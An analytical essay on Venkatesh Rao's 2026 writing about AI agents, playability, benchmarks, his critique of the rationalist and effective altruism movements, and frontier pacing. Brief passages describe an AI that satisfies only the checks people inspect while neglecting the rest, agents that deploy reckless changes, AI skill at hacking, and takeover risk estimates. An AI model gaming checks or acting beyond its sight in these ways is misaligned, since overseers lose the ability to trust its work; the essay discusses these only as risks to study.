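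Rao starts from the feedback loop, a basic idea in control engineering. An agent acts, compares what happened with what it expected, and uses the difference, called the error signal, to decide what to do next. A cheap toaster has no error signal, because it heats for a set time whatever happens to the bread.

Rao calls an agent a camera when its seeing outruns its doing, and an engine when the reverse is true. Suppose an agent is told to fix a bug in a company's billing software. In camera mode, it reads the logs, changes one line, runs a test and learns something from the result. In engine mode, it rewrites half the program and deploys it, and customers discover the mistakes. Rao says camera-like agents produce a surplus of information, while engine-like ones produce a surplus of side effects that other people have to deal with.

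He denies that an agent might be both. It is hard to see why, since the distinction depends on the balance between information and action, and that balance can shift from one minute to the next. The billing agent might investigate carefully all morning and then act recklessly in the afternoon.

Rao sees AI as a camera, and he thinks agents have looked so much like engines so far because people have mostly used them in highly "playable" domains. Chess is an example. Two people can play it by mail because each can keep an accurate board at home from the moves alone. If a player is surprised, they failed to think far enough ahead, because no new piece can have appeared. An agent in such a domain can do a great deal with very little feedback. Rao thinks this also explains why AI produces frantic activity and large bills at some companies without improving results, though he gives no figures.

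He made playability into a general theory in September 2026. According to *The Curiously Playable Universe*, a domain is playable to the extent that people can do the following:

- compress its complexity into something like the state of a game
- choose from a fairly stable set of actions
- repeat their interactions
- get feedback on what works
- rely on yesterday's lessons tomorrow

Rao's main example is mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in Lean, so a computer could check them, and it had trained on millions of problems with a clear verdict each time. Rao argues that mathematicians had unknowingly spent more than a century preparing for this by organizing their subject into abstract structures such as groups and measure spaces. Lean's library gave AI that whole structure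 to work with. On this account, AI's success reflects how mathematics was organized as much as it reflects the AI's own abilities.

AI also makes software usable in new domains. Older software needed someone to spell out a domain's rules, but a neural network can learn regularities that nobody has written down. Rao therefore expects AI to spread well beyond games and proofs. He thinks it will take much longer to reach child-rearing, friendship and diplomacy, because their goals keep shifting or the people involved react to being measured.

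Rao treats all of these accounts as provisional. A week later, he opened *Our Eukaryotic Moment* (2026) with the origin of complex cells about two billion years ago. One microbe began living permanently inside another and became the mitochondrion, and at some point genetic material became enclosed in a nucleus. Biologists still disagree about the order of events, and Rao stresses that there was no single threshold. The subtitle presents the essay as a counter to "premature ontological closure", or deciding too early what kind of thing AI is.

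### Rao's own practice

Rao wrote the June 2026 essay by hand because, he said, he didn't yet have the skill to make AI do it. Three months later he used AI for the essay on playability, and he describes how in its coda. He already had his hypothesis but kept it from the chatbot at first. He asked about Lean, then about the history of mathematics, programming and physics, to see whether the idea would come up without his naming it. He then revealed it and used the model to outline, arrange and draft the argument.

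This is a sensible precaution, since chatbots tend to go along with whatever theory a user proposes. But the test is still weak. Rao acknowledges that the hypothesis guided his questions, and he asked mainly about fields where he expected it to work.

His coding fits the camera analogy better. In several months of "vibe coding" (having AI write software from plain-language requests), he found that very little of his thinking took the form of sentences he wrote or read, and most of those sentences were there to steer the AI. He found the work more tiring than ordinary management because each word could lead to a thousand more.

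On his newsletter's About page, Rao says AI has made his essays less personal and more ambitious. He can now "trespass rudely into domains I have no business getting into", and he sees no downside. But he also points out that writing has no equivalent of Lean, the proof checker, to reject a bad argument. If AI lets him make bigger claims about more subjects with no more correction than before, his doing is outrunning his seeing, which is a concern under his own theory.

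### Testing the theories

Rao's claim that mediocre computing is harder than excellent computing looks more plausible in late 2026 than it did in 2022. In early November, a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a longstanding problem about how far quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who posed it, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had understood it.

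That same month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the group's standard for its own employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported an earlier round in October, in which the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the group's grading rubric.

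So AI can settle a famous conjecture and still fall short at an ordinary office job, which is the pattern Rao described. But the Epoch study also counts against him. In December 2022 he said AI had matched mediocre humans, yet four years later it still wasn't good enough for one small organization. He also defined realish domains as places where excellence is ill-posed, but Epoch's staff could say what good work looked like and grade it.

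Rao gives "earning a living" as a typical realish problem, and the Remote Labor Index comes close to measuring it. The index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, and human judges decide whether the results are at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026), the best agent at the index's launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, which is a fast improvement but still means it failed on most projects.

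Playability plausibly explains the gap between proofs and office work. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, but a research plan has no such check. Epoch's researchers had reached a similar view without Rao's theory. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often use tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Real work also requires a model to gather its own context.

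But "playable" can easily come to mean "whatever AI is good at". Rao says that protein structure "turned out to be" unusually playable, which he could say only after AlphaFold had succeeded. He also treats playability as a matter of degree and says that even the resistant domains aren't necessarily closed to AI, so almost any result would fit his view.

The card game *Earthborne Rangers* has written rules, and players can repeat it and count the objectives they achieve, so it should be fairly playable by Rao's conditions. But when Epoch AI tested three models from mid-2026 on it, they achieved far fewer objectives than an expert, who achieves about 20 of 21. A detailed strategy guide helped them achieve only 2 to 3.5 more. Rao could reply that the game hides information or takes too long to learn, but then his list of conditions is incomplete. Newer models may also do better, which would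 suggest that the models were the limitation.

Testing the theory would require rating domains for playability before seeing where AI succeeds. Rao comes closest to this with robotics, which he calls one of the most important tests of his hypothesis. Robots in homes and streets would have to cope with surprises, such as a drawer that sticks or a person who walks into the room. If they learn to do so, much more of the world is playable than it seems. But Rao sets no deadline or required level of performance, so it is unclear what result would prove him wrong.

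### Can mediocre AI be dangerous?

A common reply to people who find mediocre AI reassuring is that it can do great harm without getting any smarter. *Slopworld 2035* (2025), an essay by the blogger titotal, imagines a dystopia in which AI never surpasses humans, but institutions hand their work to it anyway.

Rao could accept most of this. He has never said that mediocre AI is safe, and his 2022 list of ordinary risks included programs that misread X-rays. His description of engine-like agents, which act on too little information and leave the damage to others, is close to titotal's worry. The objection is stronger against readers who take "mediocre" to mean "harmless".

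An example Rao gave in 2018 points to a subtler danger. He is a strict vegetarian, and he complains that mediocre restaurants serve whatever they can get away with. They won't leave a slice of meat in his sandwich, because he would notice, but they may put chicken stock in his soup. An AI that is mediocre in this sense would meet the requirements people check and neglect the rest. As people rely on it for work they can't easily inspect, more of its faults will go unnoticed.

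Playability raises a different concern, because some dangerous activities are very playable. A hacker can try an attack on a computer system, see at once whether it worked, and try again. If Rao is right about where AI does best, hacking should be among its strengths, and Claude Mythos 5's behavior in the British test is at least consistent with that. AI could become extremely good at hacking even if it remains mediocre at most office jobs.

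## How do Rao and the rationalists judge each other?

Rao and the rationalists have shared readers for almost twenty years, and for most of that time they argued less than one would expect given their differences. In September 2026, Rao published an essay in favor of slowing AI down, which many rationalists also want. Four days later, he published a criticism of their movement.

### The postrationalist label

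On September 5, 2014, the psychiatrist and rationalist blogger Scott Alexander posted a map of the rationalist community and its neighbors. According to Rao's *EA Safety* (2026), Alexander put Ribbonfarm in a corner and tagged it "postrationalist". That corner then became known as the place for people who had "outgrown" rationalism or were curious about things outside it. Rao has put the rationalists on his own maps, but he says they had no such effect.

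Rao describes himself more as a neighbor of the rationalists than as the former member the label suggests. He started blogging around the same time as they did and doesn't accept their basic ideas. Some people moved between the two scenes, such as the guest writers Falkovich and Manheim, and Rao became friends with many rationalists, including some "deep insiders".

The Ribbonfarm and rationalist scenes both grew out of long blog posts and start from the idea that people's ordinary ways of thinking mislead them. In response, rationalists try to make their beliefs more accurate, while Rao looks for a more interesting way of seeing. A rationalist who read "The Gervais Principle" might ask how often companies promote clueless people, and what evidence would show that they don't. Rao would probably care more about whether readers saw their own office differently afterward.

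Many rationalists begin a post with an "epistemic status", a short note on how confident they are in it. Sarah Perry once parodied the habit with the status "clown on fire, jumping out of an airplane", which Rao says probably describes his own default. But the notes are useful because they help readers judge how far to trust a claim, which Rao's readers usually have to guess.

Rao suspects that the rationalists who have heard of him see him as a clownish uncle, sometimes annoying and "mostly harmless". The LessWrong replies to his 2022 essay were more respectful. The critics rejected his argument but took it seriously enough to answer it, in one case at length.

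### The charge in "EA Safety"

Rao calls his rationalist friends "friends with footnotes". He likes them and thinks their integrity equals or exceeds his own, but he rejects their basic ideas and feels no duty to defend what they say or do. The footnote is the disagreement, and the friendship works because neither side presses it. Rao says they have therefore mostly not argued about their differences, apart from some friendly trolling. This description is odd, because he had publicly compared the rationalists' main fear to a fear of ghosts.

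Rao decided to speak up because the movement had become too big and consequential to ignore. The essay's subtitle is "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems." It adapts an old programmers' joke about people who fix a problem with a clever tool and then have to deal with the tool as well.

Rao criticizes what he calls the "EA formation". It includes effective altruism in the narrow sense, rationalism, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today), research on existential risk, AI safety and governance, and parts of the frontier AI industry. The formation has no formal membership, so Rao counts people as part of it if its ideas and methods have shaped how they think and act.

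His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The formation's stated aims, such as giving effectively and preventing catastrophe, are mostly good.
2. Its moral reasoning is unusually abstract and formal, uses little evidence from experience, and tries to cover everything.
3. Its members also feel an unusually strong duty to act on their conclusions.
4. They handle uncertainty *within* a model well, such as whether a probability is 60% or 80%, but they handle uncertainty *about* the model badly.
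5. The numbers make them look modest while their deepest assumptions go unquestioned. These include what counts as valuable, which futures matter and who gets to set priorities.
6. The formation now has great influence over AI, so other people need to check its power.

Rao also thinks that some values can't be compared on a single scale. He complains that the rationalists treat such cases as problems that better analysis could solve, when he sees them as reasons to limit where they apply their kind of analysis.

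The essay came out twelve days after Rao began using AI throughout the newsletter, so some of the phrasing may be a chatbot's.

### Does the charge hold?

Rao thinks the rationalists argue endlessly over probabilities and rarely ask whether the question makes sense. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to do all AI research by 2030. Someone who says 80% disagrees with the estimate but still accepts the model behind it, which assumes that "all AI research" is a single ability that could arrive on a particular date.

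Rationalists have noticed the problem. In a 2010 LessWrong post, Alexander argued that when an election model gives the incumbent a near-certain win, people should be much less certain, because the model could be wrong. Rao could answer that this adjustment only produces another number. He wants people to admit that their framework might be unable to represent something that others can see from another discipline, culture or moral tradition.

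A recent example partly supports each side. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model to estimate how much various policies would slow AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that one measure would delay AI by two to three days, but adds that he and his colleagues think the model slightly underestimates the delay. He openly doubts his model, but only by a small amount and in the model's own units.

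Rao has more support for his claim that the formation is short of evidence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its baggage. *eli's shortform feed*, on a rationalist forum, argues that people who take on "the biggest problems", like AI risk, get so little feedback that they never fail visibly, and so they learn less than they would from narrower work. This is close to Rao's complaint, but it also shows that people near the movement can question its methods.

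Critics often compare fear of AI to religion. In 2023, Rao called some approaches to AI safety "theologically inspired", and Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, says the step from anxiety inside the AI labs to human extinction "feels very religious". The comparison may describe how people hold a belief, but it can't show that the belief is false. Lambert's better argument is that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast.

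On the other side, Dan Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that some people with impressive forecasting records take the prospect of imminent superintelligence seriously. Forecasters find out whether they were right, so their method does depend on evidence. But a good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to an event with no precedent.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) objects in *Frontier Overhangs* to one of the deep assumptions, that everyone who may ever exist has the same moral weight as people alive today. He thinks this assumption favors safety so heavily that innovation becomes impossible. Someone who never questioned it would fit Rao's description well. But people can worry about AI without accepting it, since an AI that killed everyone would kill the people alive now.

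A bigger problem with Rao's charge is that doubting someone's model of AI risk doesn't make the risk small. If nobody understands AI well enough to trust a forecast, that is a reason to be careful as well as to distrust forecasters. Rao also has a poor record on this, since his confidence in 2022 rested on his own untested theory of experience.

Six days after "EA Safety" appeared, Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration had attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Abi Olvera, who attended her first effective altruism conference in 2017, defended the movement against that autumn's criticism in general. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) argues that people are judging the movement by its loudest minority, and that many members, even in AI safety, don't believe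 AI will kill everyone. She credits it with saving about 340,000 lives, mostly those of young children in poor countries, through measures such as bednets and malaria medicine. That work rests on a lot of evidence, so Rao's description fits the part of the formation that worries about AI much better than the whole.

### Is the EA formation one body?

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want technology to advance faster. Rao's definition covers AI safety groups and parts of the AI industry, so it would plausibly put the center and many people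 at Anthropic in the same formation.

The next day, the online magazine AI Frontiers published an essay on the same divide, Connor Williams's *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026). Williams argues that effective altruists are so closely tied to the AI companies, and so willing to let AI inherit the future, that humanists should lead instead. Rao might not welcome that either, since two days after "EA Safety" he published an essay attacking Microsoft's version of humanism as bad AI philosophy.

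Some LessWrong writers trust the labs even less. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) recommends ignoring anything the labs say about AI risk. He writes that the heads of the leading labs signed a warning about extinction in 2023 and then sped up.

Rao could reply that members of a formation don't have to agree. Members of a church can fight over doctrine and still have more in common with each other than with outsiders. This reply works better as a description of where people's ideas came from than as a warning about power, because people who share a way of thinking may still want opposite things. If some members are building frontier AI and others are campaigning to stop them, it isn't clear what the formation as a whole would do with more influence, or which part of it outsiders should restrain. Its members are already doing some of the checking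 that Rao asks for.

### The accelerationist case for pacing

Pacing means deliberately regulating the speed of frontier AI development. The idea spread in late July 2026, when over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

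Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause. A pause would stop AI development and restart it later, while pacing would let it speed up when institutions can cope and slow it down when they can't. But Leicht complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supported pacing in an essay. He wants AI to progress slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. In a passage that rahulxyz quotes, Amodei says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it is getting better at building the next generation of AI. People were reading the essay over the weekend of September 12 and 13, judging by *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

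That Sunday, Rao published his own essay on pacing, *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026). Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts the military saying "slow is smooth, smooth is fast". A soldier who rushes to reload may drop the magazine, and picking it up takes longer than reloading carefully would have. The equivalent in AI might be a company that releases agents too early, causes a serious accident and loses a year to investigations and bans.

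This reasoning fits what Rao had written in June about agents that act faster than they can see what they are doing. If companies pause between models, they can learn from their last mistakes before they make new ones. The argument also gives people who don't believe in superintelligence a reason to accept some delay.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that pacing may slow the United States little, if at all, overall. Parrack thinks America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than being a few months ahead in research. Thompson thinks the labs sincerely want pacing for safety, but he also sees a business motive. Models have improved so quickly that they have created problems for the labs, and a slower pace would give the labs time to catch up.

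Rao's support for pacing mostly follows from his 2022 position that ordinary risk management could deal with AI. Controlling speed is an ordinary safety measure. Railroads set speed limits, and drug companies test new medicines on a few people before giving them to thousands. But Rao now agrees about pacing with people whose fears he had dismissed, and who did much to promote the idea.

### How much slower?

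The phrase "slow is smooth" doesn't specify how much to slow down. In a second essay, on November 30, Amodei suggested a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version as an experiment. The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of both waiting periods, a six-week delay to a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model), and its own proposal to move computing power away from research that makes AI more capable. Lifland gives the first three figures below, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the last.

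| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to a pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI does all AI research |
| 60–90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months until AI does all AI research |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year until an "intelligence explosion" |

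Larsen and Dean say that even a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

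The accelerationist case for slowing down fits Amodei's delay of months better than Lifland's delay of years. A few months' delay could save more time than it takes by preventing one bad accident, but it's hard to see how a delay of many years could. Someone who only wants faster progress has no reason to keep delaying once it stops saving time, but Lifland would continue because he thinks the alternative could be catastrophic.

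People also mean different speeds by "fast". In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that the open letter's opponents imagine progress that is very quick by historical standards but "not all that fast" compared with what he thinks possible. An accelerationist with modest expectations might therefore find progress faster than expected even if the frontier were strictly paced.

Someone would also have to enforce the pace. Karpf argues that the AI industry can't be trusted to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. He points out that bank inspectors get results because the government can impose serious penalties.

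### Cognitive mercantilism

Rao returned to fears of AI in October with an argument from economic history. *Cognitive Mercantilism* (Rao, 2026) has 935 likes on his newsletter's list of posts, compared with 314 for "EA Safety". It draws on the historian Joyce Appleby's account of how capitalism replaced mercantilism, an older view in which one country's gain was another's loss. In Rao's summary, mercantilists believed that wealth was finite, elites had to govern the unruly poor, wealth came from controlling supply, and most people were good for nothing but farm work.

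Rao thinks people now believe the same things about intelligence. They treat it as a scarce resource to hoard, trust only experts with it, ignore the demand for it, and fear that automation will leave billions of people with nothing useful to do. The last fear proved wrong about farming. Rao can "barely keep a houseplant alive", yet he eats better than any early modern peasant. He expects most people will likewise be able to consume a lot of intelligence without producing much.

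The comparison leaves out that Rao earns his living by thinking and writing, the kinds of work that AI may take over. Appleby's early consumers worked more days each year, around 300 instead of 250, partly to buy tea, sugar and colorful cotton. If AI makes most people's work less valuable, wanting more intelligence won't help them pay for it.

The argument also has little to do with what rationalists fear most, that an AI won't do what its owners want. Grain and gold have no goals of their own, so a theory about how people produce and consume them doesn't address that risk.

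It is also a little hard to reconcile with Rao's case for pacing. In September he favored slowing frontier AI development, and in October he criticized people who want to control the production of intelligence and keep it scarce. He could hold both positions by distinguishing how fast companies build new models from who may use the existing ones. But any pacing rule strong enough to work would give somebody control over supply, and the people in charge would probably be the kind of experts he accuses of not trusting everyone else.
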